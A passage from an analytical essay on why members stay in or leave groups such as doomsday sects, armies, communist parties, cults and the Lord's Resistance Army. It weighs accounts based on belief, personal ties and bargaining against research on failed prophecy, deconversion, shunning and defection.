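Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, has replied that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He told The Debrief that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prediction failed. Kelly answers that this should not count. Festinger and his colleagues cited the Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in 1844, as a case of disconfirmed belief, and nobody thinks the Millerites should have given up Christianity when he did not appear. By the same standard, Martin's followers could keep believing in flying saucers because the failed prediction had not refuted that belief.

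Kelly has the better argument on that point, but Gulyas notes that the Laugheads believed in extraterrestrials before they met Martin and were still associating with her some years after the predicted flood failed to come. All three went to Latin America to study messages from space with the occult writer George Hunt Williamson. The Laugheads had dropped the prophecy, or at least stopped speaking about it, but had kept their outlook and their ties to Martin.

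### Dissonance outside Oak Park

Dissonance theory has had many other tests since its most famous case, so losing that case does not refute it. After a *New Yorker* article questioned the theory, partly because Martin's group had broken up, Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author responded in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They argue that the original theory never predicted that disconfirmation would always strengthen belief, or that the effect would last forever. They also cite an experiment by Daniel Batson (1975) in which Christians read an article that cast doubt on the divinity of Jesus. Those who accepted the article as true then expressed a stronger belief in his divinity.

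This defence preserves the theory but makes it less useful here. If belief grows stronger only under five conditions, and perhaps only briefly, we can infer little from the effect about whether an allegiance will last. A member could declare his faith more loudly and still leave a few months later.

Another line of dissonance research is more relevant to indoctrination because it tests whether people come to believe what others get them to say. In a 2024 study, researchers at many laboratories had students write in favour of raising tuition fees at their own university, and the students' attitudes moved towards what they had written. Dissonance theory also predicts a larger change in students who felt free to refuse, but the study did not find this difference. Harmon-Jones and her co-author reply that even students in the "low choice" condition felt fairly free, and that two reanalyses found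 more change among those who felt they had more choice. If choice matters as much as the theory predicts, a prisoner who writes a confession under threat should change less than a workshop guest who volunteers to speak for the movement. However, a shift on a questionnaire about fees is only weak evidence about loyalty that lasts for years.

### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Later studies of groups that expected the end of the world mostly did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger had described. Hardyck and Braden (1962) did not find it in a group of Pentecostals. Balch and colleagues (1983) studied a Baha'i group whose leader had predicted catastrophe, and found that the failed prediction reduced the group's size, conviction and enthusiasm. Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989) found that recruiting suffered after failed predictions among Jehovah's Witnesses, who have expected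 the end several times. Kelly lists all four studies as failed replications, but says their results match what really happened in 1954.

Scholars of new religious movements had already given up much of the recruiting claim, but many still held that groups survive. J. Gordon Melton argued in a widely cited 1985 review that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Dawson (1999) was more cautious. He warned against relying on a single small group full of covert researchers, and proposed that scholars study the general ways religious groups manage dissonance instead of testing Festinger's theory. But he too concluded that many groups survive.

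Kelly objects that the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. A group that falls apart in a week leaves few members to interview and no archive, so scholars who look back will overcount the groups that lasted for decades. Suppose 100 groups make failed predictions and 70 of them dissolve. If scholars later find nine in ten of the survivors but only one in ten of the others, they will have 27 surviving groups and 7 defunct ones, and will report a survival rate of 79% when the true rate was 30%.

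He also rechecked the cases that Melton and Dawson had used. Of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups had disintegrated at once, a third had lost many of its members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified. Dawson listed the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, although his own source acknowledged that it was defunct. Both reviews counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly's companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), concludes that the most common outcome is the end of the group, even among the published case studies, which should over-represent survivors.

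That result favours the belief account, though by less than the title suggests. A group can end while its members still believe, since they may scatter to other groups, as some of Martin's did. A group's survival also does not show that its members' belief was unshaken, because half of them may have left. Small religious groups with one leader often fail for ordinary reasons, so without a comparison with groups of the same age and size that made no prediction, it is unclear how many of these groups ended because of the prophecy.

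Kelly also finds, independently of that comparison, that groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than those that base it on a leader's revelations or claimed psychic powers. The logic of *D* and *A* would suggest the same. A Bible student who gets the date wrong has made an error of interpretation and can interpret the Bible again, but a medium's false message casts doubt on the source of all the others. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond*, which compares modern UFO groups with the oracles in Herodotus, criticizes scholars of failed prophecy for routinely blurring this distinction between a sign and its interpretation. Believers may think only that somebody misread a prophecy that outsiders consider to have failed.

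The Witnesses may instead have held together because they had congregations, families and a publishing house, whereas Martin's followers had only a living room to meet in. Groups with an old scripture probably tend to have more of these other supports as well.

### Doubt that comes before departure

Most people who leave a religion never see a prophecy fail on a fixed date. To learn whether belief weakens before they leave, researchers have to measure it while people are still members. Early deconversion studies couldn't do this, and Streib (2021), in *Leaving Religion*, called for research that followed people over time.

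His own group at Bielefeld had begun by comparing leavers with those who stayed. Bielefeld University's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* describes a survey of 129 deconverts in Germany and the United States, 100 of whom gave personal interviews, alongside 1,067 members of the groups they had left. The interviews produced four typical life stories:

- Pursuit of autonomy. An adolescent or young adult leaves the religion of his upbringing because it feels like a constraint.
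- Barred from paradise. An adult who joined a demanding group when young leaves in disappointment, sometimes after decades and sometimes by expulsion.
- Finding a new frame of reference. A member of a mainstream church finds it too loose and moves to a stricter group.
- Lifelong quest, late revision. An older person who has tried one or more traditions goes looking for another, usually a more liberal one.

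Loss of belief may play a part in any of these, but it doesn't define any of them. The ways people left suggest the same. Among the American deconverts, 66% had left organised religion without joining anything new, and 36% of those wanted to live without religion, so about a quarter of all the American deconverts had given up religion altogether. In Germany both figures were 59%, so about a third of the deconverts there had done so.

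The newer study, *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026), drew on two decades of surveys of 4,451 respondents in the same two countries. For 502 of them, it had repeated measurements, taken on average about eight years before and eight years after they reported having either left or stayed with the religion of their upbringing. It could therefore examine what came first, and it tested a wide range of traits and attitudes as possible predictors and outcomes.

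People who later reported leaving their religion had, years earlier, been less inclined to accept the truth of its texts and teachings and had rated themselves as less religious. These measures of belief and identity were two of the strongest predictors of leaving. Those who left had also been more open to new experience, less extraverted and less likely to have warm relationships with other people. Afterwards they were still less extraverted, and they showed a greater "need for cognition", meaning enjoyment of effortful thought.

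Some of these predictors also appear in the group's earlier analysis. In *Predicting deconversion*, Streib and Chen (2024) used three waves of surveys and found that low acceptance of texts and teachings, low self-rated religiosity, low extraversion and poor relations with others all came before deconversion. So did low scores for self-acceptance and purpose in life. Openness was associated with deconversion at the time of measurement but was not among the predictors over time. The two analyses draw on the same research programme, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

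Weak belief preceded exit by years, which fits the belief account and means it cannot have been just a story that leavers told themselves afterwards. But poor relationships also came first, as the personal-ties account would predict. Weak belief eight years before an exit may also mean that the teaching never took hold, in which case there was no firm belief for new information to break. The deconverts scored lower on every measure of religiosity before, during and after the change, which looks more like belief that had always been weak than firm belief that broke.

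The authors say their results support the idea of the "active deconvert", who seeks a way out and is not simply drifting or driven. They also report that the results largely confirm Streib's five criteria for deconversion, which he and Barbara Keller proposed in 2004 and which include intellectual doubt. The surveys did not measure whether the doubters had come across anything new. A decisive book, a divorce or a move to another city could go unrecorded in the eight years between surveys.

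### Why communists believed Khrushchev

The events of 1956 come closer to a test of whether new information breaks political faith, because the date of the information is known. On 25 February the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the Twentieth Party Congress that Stalin had built a cult around himself and had ordered loyal communists tortured and shot. Western newspapers printed the text in June. Over the next two years the British and American communist parties each lost thousands of members.

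Much of what he said was already known outside the movement. Victor Kravchenko, a Soviet official who had defected in Washington, described the terror and the camps in *I Chose Freedom* in 1946. When a French communist weekly called him a liar, he sued it, and a Paris court found in his favour in 1949. Most party members stayed in the party, though they could read about the trial in any newspaper.

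It is tempting to put this down to stubbornness, but a member could discount Kravchenko and believe Khrushchev while reasoning in the same way about both. What a report is worth as evidence depends on how much likelier it would be if it were true than if it were false. Suppose that a member gives the charges against Stalin a 5% chance of being true. He thinks that an anti-communist newspaper would print such charges with a probability of 90% if they were true and 80% if they were false. Then, by Bayes' rule,

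posterior odds = prior odds × (0.90 ÷ 0.80) = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 1.125 ≈ 0.059

which is a probability of about 5.6%. The report has hardly moved him. Now the head of the Soviet party makes the same charges. The member thinks this quite unlikely even if they are true, say 20%, but almost inconceivable if they are false, say 0.2%. The ratio is now 100, and the probability rises to 84%. The numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on them. An admission against interest carries weight that an accusation by an enemy lacks.

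Indoctrination had helped set the first ratio so close to one. A party that teaches its members that the capitalist press always lies does not need to keep newspapers from them. But members taught this way were vulnerable to a statement from Moscow, because they had no practised way of dismissing it. Someone who trusted the Soviet leadership had to accept the charges or conclude that the leadership was lying about Stalin, and either conclusion would change his trust in it.

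In November of the same year as the speech, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, and many of the members who left did so after that. The crackdown was new information, but members also had to defend it to neighbours and workmates. The speech also changed what communists could say to one another. Members who had kept their doubts private found out that their comrades shared them, which fits the account based on ties as well as it fits the one based on belief.

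These causes acted together on two British historians, E. P. Thompson and John Saville. After the speech they started *The Reasoner*, a duplicated journal in which party members could argue about Stalinism. The party told them to stop, they refused, and they left it that November, when Soviet tanks were in Budapest. They lost their allegiance to the party because of the facts about Stalin and, in large part, because of how the party treated people who wanted to discuss them. They remained socialists and Marxists, and the following year they founded *The New Reasoner*.

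### An open internet that few students used

Western communists had access to the facts but disbelieved the source. People living under censorship might need only access. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with university students in Beijing in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave some students a free tool for bypassing the state's internet controls. They gave others the tool and, for a limited period, also encouraged them to read foreign news with quizzes that rewarded students for knowing what the news sites had reported.

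The tool alone had little effect, because many students never activated it and those who did seldom used it to look for politically sensitive news. The students who were encouraged to read such news did so, and they kept reading it after the rewards stopped, which suggests that they had underestimated its value. They learned more about censored events, came to trust the government less, and changed their views of the economy and some of their plans. Little of what they learned spread to other students.

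The experiment separates having access to information from seeking it, two steps that the belief account tends to treat as one. Most of these students had access but did not seek the information. The design could not show how committed people would respond, because the participants were ordinary students at elite universities, and nobody had spent years teaching them to regard foreign newspapers as hostile. Their changed answers and intentions also do not establish that their conduct changed.

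Believing what one finds is a further step, which Western communists had not taken before 1956. The steps can also influence each other. A person who already half-doubts has more reason to look, as Yisroel did when he turned to forbidden scholarship online sixteen years after he first noticed contradictions in his religious texts. This may be why openness and weak belief both appeared years before the exits in Chen and Streib's data. It also makes it hard to tell whether new information causes exits, because the people who encounter it are often those whose allegiance has already begun to weaken. Messages that reach people who did not look for them, such as radio broadcasts urging rebels to surrender, avoid this problem but usually include an offer as well as facts.

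Even someone who finds the information and believes it may stay, as Yisroel did.

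## The view that allegiance rests on personal ties and breaks when they change

Yisroel stayed because of his wife and children. According to the personal-ties account, members ordinarily stay because of such ties, even if they have never doubted, and their belief also comes from the people around them.

Personal ties can produce belief without anyone deciding to believe what his friends do. A newcomer usually gets to know members before he learns much doctrine. They treat ideas he finds strange as obvious, and because he trusts their judgement on other matters, he counts their confidence as evidence. They are warm when he agrees and puzzled when he doesn't. He spends his free evenings with them and sees less of the old friends who would have laughed at the doctrine. After a year or two, nearly everyone whose opinion he values accepts it, so doubting it would mean thinking they are all mistaken.

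If belief grows through personal ties, it should also fade as those ties are lost. Departures should also come in clusters, because each one leaves the people who remain with fewer ties within the group.

### Soldiers who fought for one another

The best-known evidence comes from the German army in the Second World War. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, Shils and Janowitz (1948) asked why German soldiers kept fighting so long in a war they were losing. From interviews and questionnaires with prisoners whom the Western Allies captured late in the war, they concluded that the "primary group" mattered a great deal and that National Socialist convictions mattered little. A primary group is a small set of people who deal with one another face to face, here a soldier's squad or section.

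A soldier kept resisting, they argued, as long as this group fed him, gave him affection and respect, and regulated his dealings with authority. He stopped when the group was broken up by separation, loss of leaders, heavy casualties, a breakdown in communications, or a long failure to supply food and medical care. He then thought mainly about his own survival. Political symbols influenced soldiers only when the soldiers associated them with the satisfactions of the group. This is a military version of the claim that friendships come first and belief in the doctrine follows.

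The army had organised itself to produce such ties. It recruited units from particular regions, trained the men together, and sent the wounded back to their old comrades when they recovered.

American experience seemed to confirm the argument. Janowitz (1959), in *Sociology and the Military Establishment*, cites a study of about seventy small actions during the airborne landings in Normandy. Few succeeded if the drop had scattered the original unit, and an officer who gathered men he had never commanded almost always got poor results. Stragglers in the Ardennes were also of little use when commanders put them into unfamiliar units. However, these findings concern combat performance, and a paratrooper could fight badly under a sergeant he didn't know without becoming any less loyal to the United States.

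Personal ties can strengthen while loyalty to the institution weakens. In the summer of 1952, the psychologist Richard Christie studied 48 squads in basic training at Fort Dix, New Jersey. By the end, according to Janowitz, recruits got on better with one another but thought worse of officers, sergeants and the army. In racially segregated Black units, close-knit groups encouraged their members to see military authority as an affront to their dignity. A close-knit group therefore supports an institution only if the group's own standards favour it, and friendship alone does not explain why they would.

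### Men who fought on after their comrades were dead

Bartov (1991), in *Hitler's Army*, argues that Shils and Janowitz had the chronology backwards. The conditions they thought would dissolve an army were present on the Eastern Front, where most German soldiers fought, within six months of the June 1941 invasion. By late March 1942 the army in the East had lost more than a million men, a third of its strength, of whom over a quarter were dead or missing. About 1,250 officers died in action in the first two years of the war, and 15,000 died in the next nine months. With losses at that rate, the replacement system could not keep men from the same region together. Commanders filled gaps with whoever was available, including former industrial workers with little training, yet these troops fought on for three more years.

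He also argues that the prisoners were unreliable witnesses. They had fought in the West, where conditions were different. They were being questioned by an enemy who regarded their government as criminal, while that government was collapsing or had already fallen, so they had good reason to play down any enthusiasm for Hitler. Some may have become prisoners because they were demoralised.

Bartov then compares the two fronts. Casualties were lower in the West, so small groups survived better there, but units there were less inclined to fight to the last, which is the opposite of what the personal-ties view predicts. He attributes the difference mainly to ideology, since years of propaganda had taught soldiers that a Soviet victory would mean the end of civilisation.

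The comparison seriously weakens the claim that small groups held the army together, but it doesn't show that belief did so instead. Soldiers in the East also expected to die if the Red Army captured them, which gave them a reason to keep fighting whatever they thought of National Socialism. In the last months of the war, tens of thousands tried to leave the Eastern Front and surrender to the Western Allies. Bartov himself gives much weight to discipline, under which the army executed some 15,000 of its own men.

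A soldier whose original squad had been destroyed could still have comrades. *Psychology of “comradeship” in Hitler’s armies* (2023), an essay on the work of the historian Thomas Kühne, quotes a letter that Sergeant Kurt Kreisler wrote to his parents in February 1945. Most of his comrades were dead, and he was serving with 150 men in a recently assembled battalion. He wrote that they had become "the best of friends" at once and wanted to fight together or be wounded together. If ties can form that quickly, casualty figures are a poor measure of how many ties a soldier has. But Kreisler had been a paid leader in the Hitler Youth and had volunteered for the army at 28, so he may have bonded easily with strangers because he shared a cause with them.

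Soldiers' letters are the main evidence for belief. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, points out that many soldiers praised the regime in letters home although nobody forced them to. He also notes that Shils and Janowitz had conceded more to ideology than their conclusion suggested, since they recognised a hard core of fervent Nazis and reported that most of the rank and file believed in Hitler's good intentions until late in the war. But the letters are biased, because criticising the government could bring a death sentence. Several of those Fritz quotes also come from a published collection by students who died in the war, so men who later changed their minds or surrendered could not appear in it.

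Kühne argues that German soldiers understood comradeship as a set of widening circles, from the squad through the army to the nation, so that loyalty to the men beside them and loyalty to Germany felt like the same thing. Bartov similarly suggests that soldiers remained attached to an ideal group after the real one had gone. This may well be true, but extending comradeship this far removes much of what distinguishes the personal-ties view. A soldier doesn't know most of his nation personally, so his sense of belonging to it depends on what he believes about it, and a quarrel or transfer won't end it.

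### What set off departures from three movements

Armies shoot deserters, so religious movements whose members can walk out are a better place to see whether changed relationships end an allegiance. The American sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God of their own accord with 45 who still belonged. *Leaving Cults* (1991), a review in the *Cultic Studies Journal* of Wright's 1987 book of that name, reports that he gave everyone a questionnaire and an interview of one to two hours. The two groups were similar in age, sex and earlier religion. From the leavers' answers he drew five factors that could set off a departure:

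- Contact with outsiders. Wright calls the protective condition "insularity". A member who spends time away from the group meets people who do not share its assumptions, and has to manage without constant agreement.
- Couples. Two members who fall in love tend to leave, which Wright discusses as "dyadic exclusivity". They have someone to confide in, their feelings compete with devotion to the group, and neither has to leave alone.
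- Lack of progress. Members had made sacrifices for a great transformation that they expected soon. When it did not come, the sacrifices were harder to justify.
- Affection within the group. A movement that takes the place of a family has to go on meeting its members' emotional needs.
- Leaders who break their own rules. A member who sees a leader ignore the ideals he preaches may stop trusting both the man and the teaching.

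Three of Wright's five factors, contact, couples and affection, concern relationships. The other two fit the belief account at least as well, since the failure of a promised transformation disconfirms a belief, and a leader's hypocrisy is information about him. Wright's findings therefore support the view that ties matter, but not that only ties matter.

Wright's comparison with current members is a strength, because interviews with leavers alone can show that many had quarrelled with a leader, but not whether people who stayed had quarrelled just as often. How he found his participants weakens the comparison. The movements themselves gave him access to the members, and could have steered him towards contented ones. He found the leavers by advertising on college campuses and asking those who replied to refer others. That method reaches people who know other leavers and misses those who left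 alone and lost touch with everyone, so it probably makes leaving look more sociable than it is. The *Leaving Cults* review adds that he did not say how long the leavers had been out, and that he quoted their answers selectively. The reviewer was hostile to Wright's dismissal of mind control, but these criticisms hold whether or not Wright was right to dismiss it.

Other studies of the period had similar findings. The sociologist Janet Jacobs studied 40 former members of various groups and described how their bonds with fellow members broke first and their attachment to the leader later. Many were more attached to the leader, and gave him up only after he humiliated or rejected them. In a 1986 study of families, Wright and Piper found that parents' disapproval was the most important factor in whether a young person left. Disapproval can have this effect only if parent and child are still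 in touch.

People born into such groups have fewer outside ties to rely on. Gordey (2008), in *Religious Disaffiliation of the Second-Generation from Alternative Religious Groups*, analysed the autobiographies of people who had grown up in movements such as the Children of God and the Rajneeshees. Isolation, lack of money and having no one outside to help them had kept them in. Contact with outside society is one of four factors in her model of why they left, alongside personal abuse, failures of family life and schooling, and religious hypocrisy. Everyone in the sample had left and written a book about it, so the model may not fit people who stayed or who left without writing a book.

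### Attitudes that lasted for decades

The account also has to explain why some loyalties last long after people leave the place where they acquired them. In 1935 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began to study the political attitudes of students at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Most came from wealthy, conservative families. Most of the teachers and older students supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the students generally became more liberal the longer they stayed. Those who took little part in college life and remained closest to their parents changed least.

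Newcomb and three colleagues traced the women again about twenty-five years later. Most had kept the liberal views they formed at college, though women of their wealth and background usually voted Republican. Those who stayed liberal tended to have husbands and friends who agreed with them, while those who had returned to conservatism more often had conservative husbands.

This is what Schein's idea of refreezing would lead one to expect. Unlike the prisoners released from China, the Bennington graduates built lives among people who confirmed what they had learned. Even a small difference in everyday support could matter a great deal over such a long period. If a woman has a 1% chance each year of abandoning her views, the chance that she still holds them after twenty-five years is

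0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

but if the yearly chance is 5%, it is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a husband can have a large effect on whether his wife's opinions last without arguing her out of them.

However, the women chose their husbands and friends. A convinced liberal in 1940 was more likely to marry another liberal, and would also have been more likely to stay liberal if she had never married. Strong attitudes could therefore have produced both the marriage and the persistence. Separating the effect of social ties from that of prior attitudes would require following women whose social circle changed for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a husband's death or his employer moving him to another state.

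Bennington is also a mild case. Nobody there set out to make lifelong loyalists, and millions of other Americans shared the women's views, so it was easy for them to find liberal husbands. A former member of a sect of two hundred people would struggle to find anyone outside it who would support her faith.

### Two kinds of isolation

Isolation from outsiders helps indoctrination work, but isolation from fellow members weakens it.

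Isolation from outsiders protects an allegiance by keeping away criticism and removing the friends, lovers and employers who might give a member somewhere else to go. At Fort Dix, the recruits who adjusted worst to the army were those who stayed in touch with home. Contact depended largely on how far away their homes were, which makes it less likely that unhappy recruits were simply writing home more often. The result suggests why monasteries, boot camps and communes all restrict visits, although adjusting to basic training is not the same as lasting loyalty.

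Isolation from fellow members loosens an allegiance. The Chinese used it against American prisoners in Korea, and the American army later unintentionally did something similar to its own soldiers. Janowitz quotes a sociologist who served in 1954 and 1955 and noticed that draftees avoided becoming attached to any unit because they expected a transfer at any moment.

When a member resigns or is expelled from a group that practices shunning, the remaining members stop speaking to him, and often his own parents or children do too. Jehovah's Witnesses are the best-known modern example. If allegiance rests on personal ties, shunning should weaken whatever faith he has left, because he no longer hears the doctrine from anyone he loves and needs new friends, who will mostly be nonbelievers.

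Shunning isolates those who remain from the outsiders most likely to influence them. Former members know the doctrine and its vocabulary, can describe life after leaving, and may be relatives or old friends. Shunning keeps current members from talking with them and warns those members how they would be treated if they left.

Shunning can therefore keep doubters in, even while it drives away those who are shunned. A doubter stands to lose his family and friends if he leaves. He also risks losing them if he tells anyone what he thinks, so he cannot find out who agrees with him. In a hypothetical congregation of 100 people, 20 secretly doubt. If doubters could speak freely, one who raised the subject with five others chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding an ally. Under shunning, a doubter who confides in just one person chosen at random has a four-in-five chance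 (80 out of 99) of choosing a believer, who may feel obliged to report him. All 20 have good reason to keep quiet, and each may think he is the only doubter.

Some Jehovah's Witnesses avoid being shunned by "fading", or gradually withdrawing without formally resigning. The elders then have no resignation letter to act on, and the Witness may be able to stay in contact with his relatives as long as nobody asks what he believes.

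Shunning can also bring people back. Sue still believed when the elders expelled her, and she won reinstatement. Ties, belief or both could explain her return, since going back was the only way to recover the congregation and was also what her faith required. But this pull should weaken the longer a shunned person stays away, as more of his daily life comes to involve other people. Shunning is therefore a risk for the group, because if he does not come back soon, it has given up its main means of changing his mind.

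### People who leave alone

Some people break with a group while nearly everyone they care about is still in it. Victor Kravchenko defected in Washington knowing that he could not safely return to the people he had left behind in the Soviet Union. If personal ties sustain allegiance, such cases should be rare, and something should have weakened the person's ties before the break.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. In Chen and Streib's surveys, people who later left their religion had been less likely to have warm relationships years earlier, so many of those who seem to give up everything may have had less to lose. Kravchenko was living abroad, far from friends and family, when he defected. But his colleagues at the Soviet mission were also far from theirs, and most of them went home.

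Solitary dissent also occurs among people who stay. *Psychology of "comradeship" in Hitler's armies* describes three company commanders in the same German regiment who were ordered to kill the Jews in their districts. Only one refused, a 47-year-old reserve lieutenant and schoolteacher named Sibille. When his superior asked when he would finally become hard, he answered that in such cases he never would. He did not leave the army, and he justified his refusal partly by what he could ask of decent German soldiers, so he had not rejected his comrades. But he held to a standard that the officers around him did not enforce and that he had presumably brought from civilian life.

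A defender of the ties account could reply that Sibille was loyal to people he had known before the war, and that Kravchenko was loyal to the victims of the purges. But one could explain almost any act this way by finding someone, living, dead or imaginary, to whom the person might have felt attached. The account is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which relationships count.

If personal ties include only relationships with people a member actually sees, this view explains conduct better than belief. Yisroel lost his faith on his own, through reading, while his marriage and community were intact, which should not happen if belief depends on company. The same marriage and community then kept him observing the commandments. To the extent that he stayed for fear of being cast out, he was weighing the loss of his family against the burden of pretending.

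## The view that allegiance is a bargain and breaks when the terms change

On the bargain account, a member stays as long as staying looks better to him than the best alternative he thinks he has. Yisroel's family counts, alongside income, standing and safety, as something he would lose by leaving. A member need not be selfish, and the bargain need not involve money, though an intelligence officer who sells files to a rival service is perhaps the clearest case.

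### Satisfaction, investments and alternatives

The American psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed the best-known version of this idea, the investment model, around 1980 to explain why couples stay together. In its simplest form,

commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives

Satisfaction is how the relationship's benefits, minus its burdens, compare with what a person expected. Investments are whatever he has put into the relationship or would lose if it ended, such as years of effort, shared friends or a home. Alternatives are the best life he thinks he could have elsewhere.

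Suppose a man in a religious commune is fairly content. A former employer, who knows nothing about the commune, offers him his old job and a flat. He leaves if his commitment falls below zero. The units below are invented.

| | Satisfaction | Investments | Alternatives | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| After the offer | 3 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| An unhappy member with nowhere to go | −2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

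The offer changes the contented man's decision even though nothing in the commune has changed. The unhappy member in the last row is exactly as committed as the contented man was before the offer.

Altier and colleagues think the model could improve on lists of push and pull factors because it can explain why the same disappointment leads one member to leave but not another. If the man in the table became disillusioned and his satisfaction fell by three points, he would leave even without the job offer, while a member with ten points of investments would stay. But Altier and colleagues proposed the model as a basis for future research on terrorist groups, and it has mostly been tested on couples.

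The model also cannot be tested if anything may count as a reward. If a prisoner refuses a generous offer from his captors, a defender of the model could say that he values loyalty more than freedom, and could explain any other refusal the same way. The model becomes testable when observers can see the change in terms, such as a new law, a rise in wages or a promise of safe passage.

### Why demanding groups can keep their members

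A church that forbids alcohol, outside friendships and most entertainment can win members from a more permissive one, even if people weigh what they give up against what they get. The American economist Laurence Iannaccone explained why in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). Members of a congregation produce much of what they enjoy there, including the singing, the enthusiasm and the help in hard times, so people who turn up occasionally and contribute little make it worse for everyone else. Strict rules drive those people away and leave the rest with fewer other uses for their time.

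In a made-up congregation of 100, half the members participate fully and the other half participate a fifth as much, so average participation is 60%. Membership is worth ten points times average participation, or 6 points. Life outside is worth 2 points to a committed member and 4 to a half-hearted one, so everyone stays.

The church then bans outside entertainment. This takes 3 points from a committed member and 7 from a half-hearted one, who has more of a life outside to give up. Membership is now worth −1 to the half-hearted member, so he leaves. Once all the half-hearted have gone, average participation is 100%, and membership is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to those who remain, more than before the ban. The half-hearted have no reason to come back, since they would get only 10 − 7 = 3. But a rule that took 9 points from the committed members would drive them out too.

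When half-hearted members leave a strict church, the average commitment of its members rises, as probably happened in the Unification Church, and those who stay get a better bargain than before. Strictness may also deepen individual members' commitment, but comparing strict and lenient churches cannot show this unless researchers follow the same people over time.

Economists object to counting past sacrifices as a reason to stay. If a member gave his house to the movement ten years ago and cannot get it back, he has lost it whether he leaves or not. It is a sunk cost, and a rational person would ignore it. But he keeps his seniority, his friends and the movement's promise to look after him in old age only if he stays, so they do count as reasons to stay. Rusbult's "investments" include both kinds.

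Sunk costs sometimes influence people's decisions. In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, though all the tickets gave the same admission. The difference disappeared in the second half. A theatre ticket matters much less than a house or a career, but the result gives some reason to doubt that past sacrifices alone could keep someone loyal for decades.

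### Recruits who never agreed to join

The bargain account can also apply to people a group takes by force. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in 1988, abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people and rarely paid them. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) asked why such a group would prefer children, who are weaker than adults and take longer to train.

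Their answer begins with the recruit's alternatives. A leader can motivate his fighters by rewards or by threats, and threats do him little harm if he has no popular support to lose. But Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, says that able people have good outside options, know it, and run away if coerced. A leader who relies on threats therefore needs recruits who have poor alternatives, or think they do. Children can fill this need if they are easier to frighten, mislead and indoctrinate.

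To test this, Beber and Blattman used surveys of young people from two Ugandan districts, including 688 whom the LRA had abducted. Raiding parties took almost anyone they found, although they often released young children and older adults later. Once the researchers accounted for where and when people were born, abduction appeared nearly random. Differences between younger and older abductees are therefore unlikely to result from some having wanted to join more than others.

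Only 5% of the former captives of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) surveyed said they had ever received a material reward, while 54% had suffered severe beatings. Even so, 31% said they had at some time felt allegiance to the LRA or its leader, Joseph Kony. Among those held for more than two months, 63% said they had felt allegiance, and 26% had at some point wanted to stay. One man who spent two years with the rebels said he had been acting to survive, but for a while he forgot he was acting and became one of them.

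Of those abducted at eleven to thirteen, 34% had felt allegiance, compared with 22% of those abducted at twenty-four to twenty-six. The younger group stayed about a year on average and the older group four and a half months. A former bodyguard recalled, "Kony used to say his soldiers are young people because the adults always escaped."

Beber and Blattman think that ease of indoctrination was especially important, but the younger abductees also had more trouble getting away. When they escaped, only 38% of those taken at eleven to thirteen knew where they were, compared with 49% of the oldest group. So fear of getting lost in the bush may explain some of the extra months the younger abductees stayed.

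The LRA also worked to make the outside look worse than it was. Commanders told abductees that the rebels would kill their families if they fled. They forced 12% of the abductees to kill a relative or close friend, which gave those young people good reason to think nobody at home would take them back. In 2000 Uganda offered an amnesty to all but the most senior officers. In response, Kony banned radios and kept the offer secret even from officers, and commanders told abductees who had heard of it that it was a trick.

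A simple calculation shows what such lies can achieve. Let *p* be the recruit's estimate of his chance of getting away, *H* how much better than his present life he expects home to be, and *C* how much worse it would be if the rebels caught him. Running is worth the risk if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

With *H* = 10 and *C* = 40, he should run if he thinks his chance is better than 80%. If his commanders convince him that his village will reject him and the army may shoot him, *H* might fall to 2, and he would need a chance of more than 95%. The commanders have then kept him even though they haven't fed him better, guarded him more closely or made him believe in the cause.

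Even so, about 82% of abductees eventually escaped and survived. Fewer than 1% were thought to remain with the LRA, and the rest had probably died. Many had been with the rebels only briefly, so these figures don't show how many indoctrinated fighters stayed. But in interviews, long-term members often described a moment of "awakening". One realised that only the leaders got anything from the looting. Another stopped believing the promises of victory and riches after years of fighting without success. A leader can promise future rewards without giving anything at first, but eventually he has to keep the promise or find new recruits who still believe it.

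### Telling fighters they could come home

In the early 2000s, two Ugandan radio stations began broadcasting appeals to LRA fighters to surrender. After a military offensive in 2008 scattered the LRA across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, the United Nations and several charities expanded the broadcasts through local FM stations. Some programmes explained the amnesty and where to go. In others, parents promised forgiveness, or former fighters described their lives since returning.

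Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, estimated what these broadcasts achieved. Simply comparing places that had a station with places that didn't would mislead, because the UN and the charities may have built stations where the fighting was worst, or where it was about to ease. The economists instead used the fact that hills block FM signals. Two places can be equally far from the same antenna, and one of them may receive the programme while the other lies behind a ridge. Their working paper, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018), sets out the method:

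1. They surveyed the stations to learn when each one broadcast appeals, for how many hours a day, and with what equipment. Nineteen stations were active between 2008 and 2015.
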